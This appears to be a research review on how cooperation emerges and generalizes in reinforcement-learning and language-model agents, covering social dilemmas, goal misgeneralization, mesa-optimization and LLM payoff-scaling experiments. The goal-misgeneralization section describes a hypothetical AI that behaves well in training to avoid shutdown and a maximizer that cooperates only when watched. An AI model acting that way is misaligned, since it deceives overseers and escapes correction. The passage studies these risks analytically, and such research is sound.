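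When Leibo and colleagues gave the players larger neural networks, defection became more common in Gathering and less common in Wolfpack. They attribute this to larger networks making the harder behavior easier to learn. In Gathering, the harder behavior is defection, because a player has to aim to attack its rival but can collect apples peacefully while almost ignoring it. In Wolfpack, it is cooperation, because wolves have to coordinate to hunt as a pair but can hunt alone without watching each other. A forecast based on the payoff matrix would miss this difference, because the matrix doesn't show how hard a behavior is to learn. André and Nolfi's robots failed to evolve reciprocity for a related reason.

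The effect of patience also differs from what the repeated prisoner's dilemma suggests. Tit-for-tat works only when players have enough to gain or lose in later rounds, but in both worlds the learners that gave more weight to future rewards defected more. This makes sense in Gathering, because an attacker benefits only later, when it has the apples to itself. The learners also acted only on what they could currently see and had no memory of earlier attacks, so they could not respond to how the other player had treated them. The experiment therefore shows how selfish learners behave when reciprocity is unavailable, and is not evidence against reciprocity.

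### Tit-for-tat for agents that can only move

Giving learners a memory does not guarantee that they will reciprocate. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) trained pairs of learners that could remember only the previous round of an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each game began as if both players had just cooperated and had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The learners could have adopted tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift, but they became reliably cooperative only when the payoffs made cooperation the better move regardless of what the other player did.

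Evolving populations often do better in this game, because a few reciprocators can establish themselves among defectors by meeting one another. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that this cannot happen with a single pair of learners. Reciprocity can therefore fail to emerge when agents learn rather than evolve, even in the same game.

Lerer and Peysakhovich built reciprocity into their agent, approximate Markov tit-for-tat. It first plays with a copy of itself to learn a selfish policy, where each player's reward is its own score, and a cooperative policy, where each player's reward is the sum of both scores.

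The agent then meets a new partner and begins with the cooperative policy. After each of the partner's moves, it estimates how much the partner gained by departing from that policy:

D = Q(the partner's actual move) − Q(the cooperative move).

Q is the partner's expected total reward if it makes that move and both players then cooperate. To estimate D, the agent simulates the game many times from the current position. The partner makes its actual move in half of the simulations and the cooperative move in the other half, and the agent compares the partner's average reward between the two halves.

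The agent keeps a running total of these gains. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for long enough that the partner loses more than its total gain times a safety factor. Suppose the partner has gained 1 point, the safety factor is 2, and the partner loses 0.05 points per turn of selfish play compared with cooperation. The punishment then has to last more than 40 turns. Afterwards the agent clears the total and returns to cooperation whatever the partner did, whereas ordinary tit-for-tat would wait for the partner to cooperate first.

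Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the agent in Coins, where two players move around a five-by-five board. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2. The table shows the average score of the strategy in each row against the partner in each column. "Grim" cooperates until its partner makes a move that its own cooperative policy would not have made, and then plays selfishly for the rest of the game.

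| Strategy | Cooperative partner | Selfish partner | Markov tit-for-tat | Grim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 68 | −56 | 65 | −56 |
| Selfish | 109 | 2 | 32 | 3 |
| Markov tit-for-tat | 69 | −14 | 63 | −14 |
| Grim | 109 | 2 | 33 | 2 |

The cooperative and selfish policies form a prisoner's dilemma, with T = 109, R = 68, P = 2 and S = −56. Against Markov tit-for-tat, however, a partner earns 65 by cooperating and only 32 by being selfish. Lerer and Peysakhovich found that a new learner trained against Markov tit-for-tat came to cooperate, while learners trained against an unconditional cooperator learned to exploit it.

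Grim failed even against its own copy, because there are many equally good routes to a coin and two cooperative players soon make moves that the other didn't expect. A player can recognize defection from the move itself in the matrix game, but in Coins it has to look at what the move achieves. Markov tit-for-tat does this by measuring the partner's gain, so a partner that did harm without gaining anything would build up no debt and go unpunished.

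The results are less clear for a second game, a version of Pong in which the loser of each point loses twice as much as the winner gains. Lerer and Peysakhovich report in their summary that a partner of Markov tit-for-tat earns 2.5 points more by cooperating than by being selfish, but in their full results the partner scores −4 either way. They also could not get the retraining experiment to work in Pong.

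Tit-for-tat needs only the partner's last move, while the new version needs two policies trained for its world, a way to simulate that world, and knowledge of the partner's rewards. Someone must also decide what counts as cooperation. Adding up the players' scores is a reasonable measure in a symmetrical game, but may not be when players differ in what they need or contribute. The principle of tit-for-tat carries over to a richer world, which supports the first view. But researchers had to adapt it, and an agent that had learned Coins would have to train again before it could reciprocate in Pong.

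### Evolving the reward and learning the behavior

Robson argued that evolution can give individuals values and leave them to learn which actions serve those values. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, built a system that works this way. Each agent learned its policy by reinforcement, with a reward that combined the points it earned and an "intrinsic" reward that depended on how well every player had recently done. A small neural network calculated the intrinsic reward, and the network's weights evolved by mutation and selection.

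The agents played in groups of five in two worlds. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted aquifer, and cleaning earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby, so a group that picks everything destroys its own supply. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) calls the first type a public goods dilemma, because individuals have to make a sacrifice to provide something that everyone uses, and the second a commons dilemma.

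Wang and colleagues varied which agents played together and how they scored the reward networks for selection. "Assortative" matching grouped agents that had recently been cooperative.

| Matching | Reward network | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special matching | None | About 0 points for the group | About 400 |
| Random | One per agent, selected for that agent's score | No better | Somewhat better |
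| Assortative | None | No better | No better |
| Assortative | One per agent, selected for that agent's score | Very high | Very high |
| Random | One shared by all five, selected for the group's score | Very high | Very high |

Evolutionary theory predicts the result in the second row. An agent that cares about others cleans the aquifer while its companions eat the apples, so it leaves fewer descendants. Assortative matching protects such agents, but it requires a reliable signal of how cooperative each agent is. In this experiment the program measured cooperativeness directly, for example by counting how often an agent had cleaned, whereas agents in Avida had only indirect signals.

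Sharing a reward network avoids the need for a signal. In each episode, the program drew one network from a separate population and gave it to all five players, whose own policies still competed on individual scores. A reward network gained nothing when one player did well at the others' expense, so the networks faced no dilemma. The method could help a developer who controls every agent, but it doesn't explain how concern for others would spread among agents that compete individually.

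The evolved networks also differed between the two worlds. In Cleanup, an agent only needed to find it rewarding when other players were rewarded. In Harvest, the network combined two terms of opposite sign, perhaps because agents also had to discourage others from taking too much. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two worlds call for different social preferences. They did not give the network evolved in Cleanup to new learners in Harvest, or the reverse. That would have been a good test of whether an evolved motive carries over better than an evolved policy.

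### New partners in familiar worlds

By 2021 researchers had many such worlds but usually tested agents with the partners they had trained with. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced a standard set of about 85 scenarios to test how agents cope with unfamiliar partners. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 250 scenarios in over 50 worlds.

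A Melting Pot scenario combines a world, called the substrate, with a "background population" of ready-made players. The agents under test, the "focal population," can train in the world for as long as their designers like but never meet the background players beforehand. In some scenarios the focal agents are the majority and have to sustain cooperation when a few strangers arrive. In others they are visitors and have to fit in with the majority's customs. One background player in Cleanup, for example, cleans only when others are cleaning. The score is the average reward of the focal agents. Melting Pot therefore tests how well agents transfer to new partners but, by design, not to new worlds.

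*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 competition that used four of the worlds, including Cleanup and a spatial version of the prisoner's dilemma. Twenty-three teams reached the final evaluation, on 51 scenarios they had not seen in full. Eight teams did better than the best existing method.

The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each world instead of training its agents. The rules included a search algorithm for finding routes and a way to tell the team's own agents from strangers. Trivedi and colleagues also found that high-scoring teams were often bad for the background players. In one recorded episode, two focal agents eliminated the only stranger and then divided the territory between themselves. Their behavior resembles the handshakes that Knight and colleagues found.

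Unlike Knight and colleagues' machines, which competed to take over a population, agents in Melting Pot were rewarded only for their own results, so a stranger's failure did not in itself benefit them. But they could remove a stranger and take its share, which no player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can do. Rewarding a high payoff favored cooperation with strangers in Harper and colleagues' tournaments, but it may therefore favor aggression when agents can profit from attacking.

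In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later analyzed the entries with a statistical model that infers an agent's abilities from its scores and the demands of each scenario. The top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that required no prosocial ability, and some lower-ranked ones were better at particular kinds of cooperation. The estimates depend on researchers' labels for each scenario, which Tešić and colleagues recommend improving. Still, the contest score was a poor measure of cooperation in both analyses. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes the contest's successor, Concordia, which tests language-model agents.

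### What researchers added in 2026

Several newer papers try to remove assumptions made by earlier methods. Wang and colleagues had let every agent see how much reward the others received. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) points out that this information rarely exists outside a simulation. It proposes that an agent learn what it finds rewarding and use this to estimate, from what happens to others, how well they are doing. The agent could misjudge a partner whose needs differ from its own. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) takes up Lerer and Peysakhovich's problem, asking how an agent that learns only from its own reward can maintain cooperation, resist exploitation and get a defector to cooperate.

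*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) uses automated search to improve the code that controls agents in sequential social dilemmas. The paper attributes the resulting cooperation to joint optimization, not to an equilibrium among self-interested players. A player that cares only about its own reward might therefore do better by not cooperating. The same caution applies to Wang and colleagues' shared reward networks.

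The matrix game gives the most informative result for the three views. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents to play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, reading the whole history of the game before each move. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against memory-one strategies with randomly chosen probabilities, without being told which kind of partner it had. Both learning methods they tried led to cooperation, although each agent was trained only to maximize its own reward.

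Weis and colleagues traced this to a sequence of steps. An agent that meets many different strategies learns to identify the one it is facing and adjust during the game. That makes it vulnerable to extortion, in which a partner steers it into cooperating while keeping the larger share for itself. When the researchers froze one such agent, a new learner came to extort it. When they trained two extortionists against each other, each pushed the other into cooperating more.

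Variety among partners was necessary, since agents that trained only with another learner ended up defecting. But it was not sufficient, since agents that met the same range of partners also ended up defecting if they were told at the start of each game whom they faced. This refines the third view, because variety seems to help only if agents must learn about their partners during play.

These agents' cooperation also depends on their partner's strategy. They learn the best response to whatever fixed strategy they meet, so they defect against a partner who always cooperates, and they would presumably exploit such a partner in a new setting too. Weis and colleagues tested only the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each move shows whether the partner cooperated. In a world like Cleanup, an agent would have to infer this from its partner's movements, and a partner that walks away from the aquifer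 may have stopped contributing or may be taking its turn at the apples.

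## Telling a cooperative goal from a cooperative heuristic

Weis and colleagues trained agents that cooperated because cooperating was the best reply to their partners. An agent that wanted its partner to do well could have made the same moves, and so could one that followed a rule with no aim. How each would behave in a new setting depends on why it cooperates, which may not be clear from its moves alone.

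### Three agents that make the same moves

Consider a donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and a 90% chance of another round. Every partner plays tit-for-tat and nobody makes mistakes. Three agents enter this game:

- The copier also plays tit-for-tat, repeating its partner's last move.
- The maximizer knows how its partner plays and does whatever will earn it the most in the long run.
- The carer adds half of its partner's payoff to its own and maximizes the sum.

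The copier, the maximizer and the carer all cooperate in every round. The copier never sees a defection to copy. The maximizer cooperates because it expects 20 points from steady cooperation, about 11 from alternating between defection and cooperation, and 3 from always defecting. The carer loses 1 point by giving but values the other player's 3-point gain at half, so it would give even if there were no next round.

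Each agent earns 20 points on average, so selection on scores can't favor one over another. Watching more rounds wouldn't help an observer tell them apart either, because their records are identical.

The game can be changed in four ways. In one version, everyone knows which round is last. In another, the partner can't see the agent's choice in one round and assumes the agent cooperated. In a third, the give and withhold buttons swap functions, and everyone knows it. In the fourth, a new button lets the agent give up 1 point to send its partner 3, and the partner never learns where the points came from.

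| Situation | Copier | Maximizer | Carer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | Gives | Gives | Gives |
| Known last round | Gives | Withholds | Gives |
| Unobserved choice | Gives | Withholds | Gives |
| Swapped buttons | Gives every second round | Gives | Gives |
| New costly gift | Never uses it | Never uses it | Uses it |

After the swap, the copier starts by pressing the button that used to give and now withholds. Its partner gives in the first round and retaliates by withholding in the second. Since the copier presses whatever its partner last pressed, the two take turns giving for the rest of the match.

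No single change separates all three agents. Someone who tested only the last round could mistake the copier's habit for kindness, and someone who tested only the swapped buttons could mistake the maximizer's self-interest for kindness.

The size of the benefit also helps tell the agents apart. In a known last round, the carer gives only if half of b is more than c, so it stops when b falls below 2. The copier would keep giving even if the gift had become useless or harmful to its partner. A good test for concern therefore includes acts that used to help the partner but no longer do. It should also include some very large benefits, because an agent that cares only a little about its partner will otherwise look like the maximizer.

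With more varied partners, the agents would have behaved differently from one another in the original game. Against a partner that always defects, the copier gives only in the first round, the maximizer never gives, and the carer gives in every round. But the carer loses a point each time, so selection on scores would disfavor it.

A maximizer is harder to detect if it suspects a test, because it will give whenever it thinks someone may be watching. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical AI system of this kind. It has an unwanted goal but knows that its developers may shut it down if it behaves badly, so in training it acts exactly like a system with the right goal.

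### Competence without the intended goal

An agent can fail in a new setting by losing its competence, so that it no longer does anything sensible, or by misgeneralizing its goal, so that it competently pursues the wrong thing. Shah and colleagues judge goal misgeneralization by behavior, so the system doesn't need to represent a goal internally or want anything. It must be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little extra tuning would bring the ability out, but act as if it had another goal that fitted the training equally well.

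Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) use a stricter test in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They compare two explanations of an agent's path, one in which the agent pursues a goal and one in which it follows a fixed rule for each position. If the agent scores badly but the goal explains its path better, it has misgeneralized its goal.

Langosco and colleagues tried this test in a small grid world. For a path that led to where the target had been during training, it gave a 99.99% probability that the path came from pursuing a goal. The probability was only 7% for a path from a policy that had memorized a route and got lost when it started elsewhere. Such a test might distinguish the copier from the other two agents. However, the researchers say that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds and that systems with several agents don't fit the framework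 naturally.

A developer should respond differently to lost competence than to a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better model of the world usually makes a planner more reliable, but a planner with the wrong goal will pursue that goal more effectively. A maximizer that predicted its partner better would find more rounds in which it could safely defect.

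Whether the three agents misgeneralize depends on what their designer wanted. If the designer selected for score and wanted a high score, the maximizer behaves correctly in the last round, while the copier and the carer each give up a point. If the designer wanted cooperation, the mistake was selecting for score. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this goal misspecification, in which the training objective fails to capture what people intend, and notes that it can occur together with misgeneralization. Most of the evolutionary experiments selected for payoff, so an agent that stops cooperating when cooperation no longer increases its payoff has often generalized as selection favored.

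### A coin and a misleading partner

Langosco and colleagues' best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent avoids monsters and obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers placed it at random, the agent still handled the obstacles well but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

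Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were. The original agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, so it probably collected coins only when it happened to run into them.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent needed keys to open chests but was rewarded only for opening the chests. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key made sense. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all. Training had led it to pursue keys for their own sake. Similarly, an agent that first cooperated to raise its score could come to cooperate even where doing so earned it nothing.

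Shah and colleagues also describe a case that involves a partner. An agent had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed from one episode to the next, gaining points for each correct visit and losing points for each wrong one. In training, an expert that knew the order was sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow it and remember the route. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always chose a wrong sphere. The agent followed it around, losing points, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

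The agent could observe its own rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop. When Shah and colleagues instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This loss of competence did much less damage.

This agent resembles the copier, because following the partner had always worked in training. The case is better evidence than most, because the agent came from other researchers' work on social learning and nobody had built it to fail. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their other examples to show the effect, so those examples are weak evidence of how often it occurs.

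### Does the agent know about the coin?

Later experiments tried to fix the CoinRun agent without placing coins at random in its rewarded training levels. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent reached the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, and that the standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive. A second agent, ACE, kept learning in levels with coins in new places but received no information about rewards there. It sometimes turned back for a coin where the standard agent stayed stuck.

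In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let the agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking improved its results, but when the decision to ask depended on its internal state, the agent asked only after making a mistake. Trinh and Nguyen's explanation is that the internal state doesn't seem to represent the coin at all.

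If so, saying that the agent prefers the end of the level to the coin is misleading, since it may never have learned to tell a coin from the background. This makes it harder to distinguish a wrong goal from a missing ability. An agent formed in a game where its partner's welfare never affected its score might likewise have no representation of that welfare. It wouldn't be indifferent to its partner in the way the maximizer is, and it would have to learn to recognize its partner's welfare before it could learn to care about it.

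### The argument from evolution

Many writers on AI safety connect these failures to human evolution. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution selected our ancestors for how many copies of their genes they passed on.
2. It produced brains with goals of their own, such as food and companionship, which served reproduction under ancestral conditions.
3. In modern conditions, people pursue these goals in ways that no longer serve reproduction, and some decide not to have children.
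4. Machine learning also selects a system for its results in training and not for what it aims at.
5. A trained AI may therefore have goals that match the intended ones only in training.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the most careful version of this distinction. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. According to the paper, plants carry out heuristics that evolution selected, while humans also pursue goals. A network that has learned to search in this way is a "mesa-optimizer."

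Hubinger and colleagues explain with a simple model why training might produce one. Suppose training can supply P units of optimization, where each unit halves the set of remaining possibilities, and the agent will face N situations that each require a different policy. Training can spend everything on ready-made responses, which gives each situation P/N units. Or it can spend f(x) units on building an agent that does x units of search for itself in whatever situation it meets. Each situation then gets

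(P − f(x))/N + x.

Building an agent that searches is the better use of training when the number of situations, N, is greater than f(x)/x, where x is the amount of search the agent does in each situation and f(x) is the training needed to build it. If an agent that does 10 units of search takes 50 units of training to build, search is worth building once there are more than five situations. This supports the third view's claim that breadth matters.

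But the model doesn't predict which goal the agent will pursue. Hubinger and colleagues expect a complex world to favor substitutes for the real objective, because they take less thought to act on. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain can avoid stubbing its toe without that reasoning.

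They also give an example of two goals that training can't separate. Pressing a button turns on a lamp after ten seconds, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. An agent that wants to press the button and one that wants the lamp on will behave identically. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, but training selects for behavior, so it can't favor one agent over the other.

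This reasoning doesn't depend on human history, and Hubinger and colleagues present evolution only as "an evocative analogy." They also note that evolution can shape a brain only through DNA, and that early humans had no way to learn from experience that genes existed. A network's training data, by contrast, may make the intended goal much easier to infer.

### Where the comparison with training may fail

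Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that people did not move from a training environment to a new one. Brains learn throughout life, so a child born today learns from modern experience. Pope therefore treats ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs. The differences in their behavior don't show how a single trained system would behave in a new environment.

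Pope adds that evolution works on two levels. It shapes the brain's learning process and rewards, and the brain then makes over a billion updates in a generation without correction from evolution. He thinks the gap between human values and reproduction was easy to predict from this arrangement, which AI developers don't use. A commenter on his post later asks whether training models to reason at length before answering brings the two levels back. One reply is that such training can respond to the content of the reasoning, whereas evolution can't respond to what an organism perceives.

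Pope's objection applies to some cases of evolved cooperation more than others. Axelrod's strings don't learn during a match, so moving one to a new tournament is training followed by deployment. The objection applies more strongly to the claim that people's generosity to strangers is left over from ancestral life, because people have also learned from their own dealings with strangers. Wang and colleagues' agents had evolved rewards and learned policies, so they come closest to the two-level process that Pope describes.

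*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* disputes that human intelligence was a failure by evolution's standards, since it has greatly increased the number of copies of human genes. The paper also argues that if intelligent species usually lost interest in reproducing, some should have died out that way and left traces of their civilizations, but there are none. This is a fair point about the species so far, though a goal can serve its original purpose on average and still fail in particular settings.

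These replies weaken the evolutionary analogy considerably. They don't affect the CoinRun and misleading-partner experiments, in which researchers trained an agent in one setting, moved it to another and watched it pursue the wrong thing. Those experiments support the conclusion better than human history does, although they involve small systems and don't show how common the problem will be.

Pope and Alex Turner also have an alternative account of where values come from, called shard theory. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) describes values as influences on decisions that reinforcement has built up and particular contexts activate. For example, if a friend's smile activates a person's reward system, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. Over time, these thoughts form an influence that favors friendship. In an interview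 on AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, the interviewer asked Pope whether advanced AI will single-mindedly maximize one objective or have a mixture of such desires.

On this account, an agent may have learned several context-dependent influences rather than a single goal. It could give up points to send the gift to a partner who had just thanked it, but keep the points when the partner was only a number on a screen. It would pass some tests for concern and fail others, without having deceived anyone. A cooperative influence could survive a change of setting even if others did not, which offers some hope. But the surviving influences may not be good ones, since reinforcement could also produce a tendency to run to the right that was useful only in the setting where the agent learned it.

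### Two kinds or two ends of a scale

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a goal from a heuristic by how a system works internally. Any behavior fits some goal, if only the goal of behaving in exactly that way, so observation alone can't prove that a system is searching. They also say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* defines goals more broadly, counting implicit representations as goals if they play the same role as an explicit objective.

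A real network can lack a single goal, as the CoinRun agent did. One part of the agent chose actions, and another, the critic, estimated how much reward would follow. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave the highest value to positions beside the wall at the end of the level. When they made that wall passable, the agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The critic had learned to value the wall, while the part that chose actions had learned to go right.

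A scale therefore seems more useful than two categories for predicting behavior. The more changes an agent can handle by finding new ways to produce the same result, the closer it is to the goal end. The copier is near the heuristic end. Lerer and Peysakhovich's version of tit-for-tat is closer to the goal end because it judges a partner's move by its effect, but it needs retraining for each new environment. The Bayesian Reciprocator is closer still, because it can choose among gifts it has never seen by comparing their payoffs.

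Even so, the Reciprocator values only players it judges to be like itself. It meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer because it has an explicit objective and searches for actions that serve that objective. But a researcher who tested it with only one kind of partner would misjudge which players it values.

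## Language models in matrix games when payoffs, stakes or wording change

Unlike tit-for-tat, a language model receives the payoffs in its prompt before each move, so the same model can respond when they change. Its training on human writing, including decades of work on the prisoner's dilemma, also gives it information that no evolved strategy had. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), for example, Llama 4 Scout generated text mentioning tit-for-tat as a possible strategy while playing a different game, the Traveler's Dilemma.

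A model that cooperates may therefore be responding to the payoffs, responding to the wording around them, or giving a familiar answer that depends on neither.

### The same game with larger numbers

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the equilibria unchanged. An agent that cares only about the stated payoffs, and values them in proportion to their size, should therefore make the same moves, so any change in its behavior needs another explanation.

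In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. Pairs of agents played ten-round games in English or Vietnamese, with payoffs multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. The researchers ran 40 games per setting. They report that cooperation was sensitive to incentives and differed between languages.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to ten scales, from 0.01 to 1,000, with five newer models and five languages. Two copies of a model played a game with a known length of ten rounds. The prompt described a criminal interrogation and gave the payoffs as penalties to minimize. At the original scale, each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 0 and its partner received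 10. Each player's prompt also included either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish."

The table summarizes the 10,000 games. Its last two columns show how many percentage points more a model cooperated when the prompt called it cooperative than when the prompt called it selfish.

| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation across scales | Effect of "cooperative" at the two smallest scales | Effect at the other eight |
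|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% to 45% | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% to 68% | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% to 87% | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% to 49% | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% to 91% | −44.1 | −30.3 |

The differences between scales are unlikely to be due to chance. Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels 2,000 times, and for four of the five models no shuffle produced a range of cooperation as wide as the real one. As the numbers grew, GPT and Grok cooperated more, Qwen cooperated slightly less, and Claude's cooperation fell and then recovered, so averaging the five models hides much of the variation.

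Risk attitude could explain part of the change, because a player that gives extra weight to large losses might become more cautious as the penalties grow. However, most of the change occurred at or below the original scale, where the penalties were small. Imitation of people does not explain the change well either, because larger stakes usually affect people modestly, mostly in one direction within a given game, and matter most when they are large relative to a person's income.

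The wording is a more promising explanation. The interrogation story and the line about the player's character stay the same when the penalties shrink, so they may influence the model more when a penalty is only 0.02. Numbers below 1 are also rarer in text, and models split them into different tokens. Han and colleagues consider both explanations possible, as well as differences in how companies train their models, but their experiment could not distinguish between them. The story may also have made the instruction ambiguous, since a "cooperative" suspect could be one who helps the police.

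The Arabic and Chinese prompts described the numbers as penalties but told the player to maximize its reward. A model that simply sought the largest number would have chosen the option that the researchers count as cooperation, which makes the languages hard to compare. The contradiction does not explain the effect of scale, since four of the five models were most sensitive to scale in English.

Stakes can also matter in evolutionary models. In one common model, a player copies another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is the other player's payoff advantage and β is the strength of selection. If β is 0.1, an advantage of 2 gives a 55% chance of copying, and an advantage of 20 gives 88%. Larger payoffs therefore strengthen selection, and in Han and colleagues' calculations they helped the always-defect strategy take over. The language models' pooled behavior moved in the opposite direction,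 mainly because of GPT and Grok. The evolutionary model would have poorly predicted the behavior of these agents, which did not evolve during the experiment.

### Paying to prevent a disaster that cannot happen

Testing whether models respond to changes that should affect their choices is just as important as testing whether they ignore scaling, which should not. Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 defected less as cooperation became more rewarding. In *CoopEval* (2026), however, cooperation in repeated games did not change as the chance of another round varied from 0.7 to 0.9. This is a mistake only if cooperation stops being worthwhile somewhere in that range.

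In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) told small open models that their partner would change between rounds, which removes much of the reason to reciprocate. Several of the models still cooperated more than 80% of the time, compared with 28.5% for people in comparable experiments.

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested incentives more thoroughly with a game designed to study climate cooperation. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a disaster destroys everything they have left with probability p.

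If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average. If everyone contributes an equal share of 20, each keeps 20 for certain. The group therefore does better on average by contributing nothing when p is below 0.5, and by just reaching the target when p is above 0.5. At p = 0.1, for example, each player keeps an average of 36 if nobody contributes, compared with a certain 20 if everyone contributes an equal share.

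The researchers tested one model from each of five companies. They first had six copies of the same model play together at eleven levels of risk. In their original prompt, they called the pool a "climate account" and told the group that it "must" reach the target, but gave the player no goal of its own. In a later version, they used neutral wording and told the player that only its own final cash payoff mattered. The table shows the average contribution per player.

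| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, cash goal | 10% risk, cash goal | 90% risk, cash goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Four of the five models contributed even with no risk (first column), when a contribution costs the player money and helps nobody. Neither caution nor concern for others can explain this. With the original prompt, all but Grok also contributed about 20 at every positive level of risk. Human groups in the original experiment reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

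This may be partly because the goal was unstated, and a player given only a target could reasonably assume that its job was to reach it. At zero risk, neutral wording alone made little difference, but adding the cash goal almost stopped Claude and Gemini from contributing. Yet both paid their full share at 10% risk, which only a very cautious player would do. Only GPT moved from a small contribution at low risk to a full share at high risk.

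When Huynh and colleagues asked Claude, Gemini and GPT in separate prompts which plan had the higher average payoff, the models mostly answered correctly at both low and high risk. They still contributed the same amount at both risk levels in the game, so lack of knowledge does not explain the pattern either.

These results support the view that cooperation is a heuristic, here the habit of paying an equal share. They also complicate the idea that varied experience produces general cooperation, since few agents have been trained on more varied material than a language model. But training on text about many games is different from being selected for payoffs in them.

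### Responding to partners

The same models responded much more to their partners than to risk. Huynh and colleagues placed each model with five scripted players that always contributed 0, 2 or 4, or copied the group's average. They found the best response by checking all 59,049 possible sequences of ten moves. The models matched the best response exactly in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all of those it was the equal share they usually contributed.

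Even so, when each partner always gave the same amount, the type of partner accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in what four of the models contributed. Risk accounted for at most 5%, but would have accounted for half for a player that always made the best response.

When partners always contributed 0 or always contributed 4, the pool had either reached the target or could no longer reach it after about six rounds. Claude, Gemini and GPT then contributed almost nothing, while Qwen and Grok kept contributing. Grok gave an average of 16.2 units to pools that were already full. The prompt did not show the running total, so poor arithmetic may explain some of these contributions.

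When each member contributes only an equal share, the group also misses the target if anyone gives less. Groups of six Gemini agents never missed the target, but when Qwen replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and then nothing in the last. Groups of Claude or Grok agents contributed more than necessary, so they could make up for this shortfall.

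Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from these mixed groups to calculate which model would spread if agents copied those that earned more. Within a group, whoever contributes less earns more, so selection favored Qwen when the population was a single group of six agents. At 90% risk, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if a model was chosen at random. In a population of 30 that mixed between groups, selection favored Gemini at moderate and high risk. As with Knight and colleagues' handshakes, the outcome depends on whether selection rewards earning a lot or earning more than one's partners. However, the winner could change when the researchers removed one of the models.

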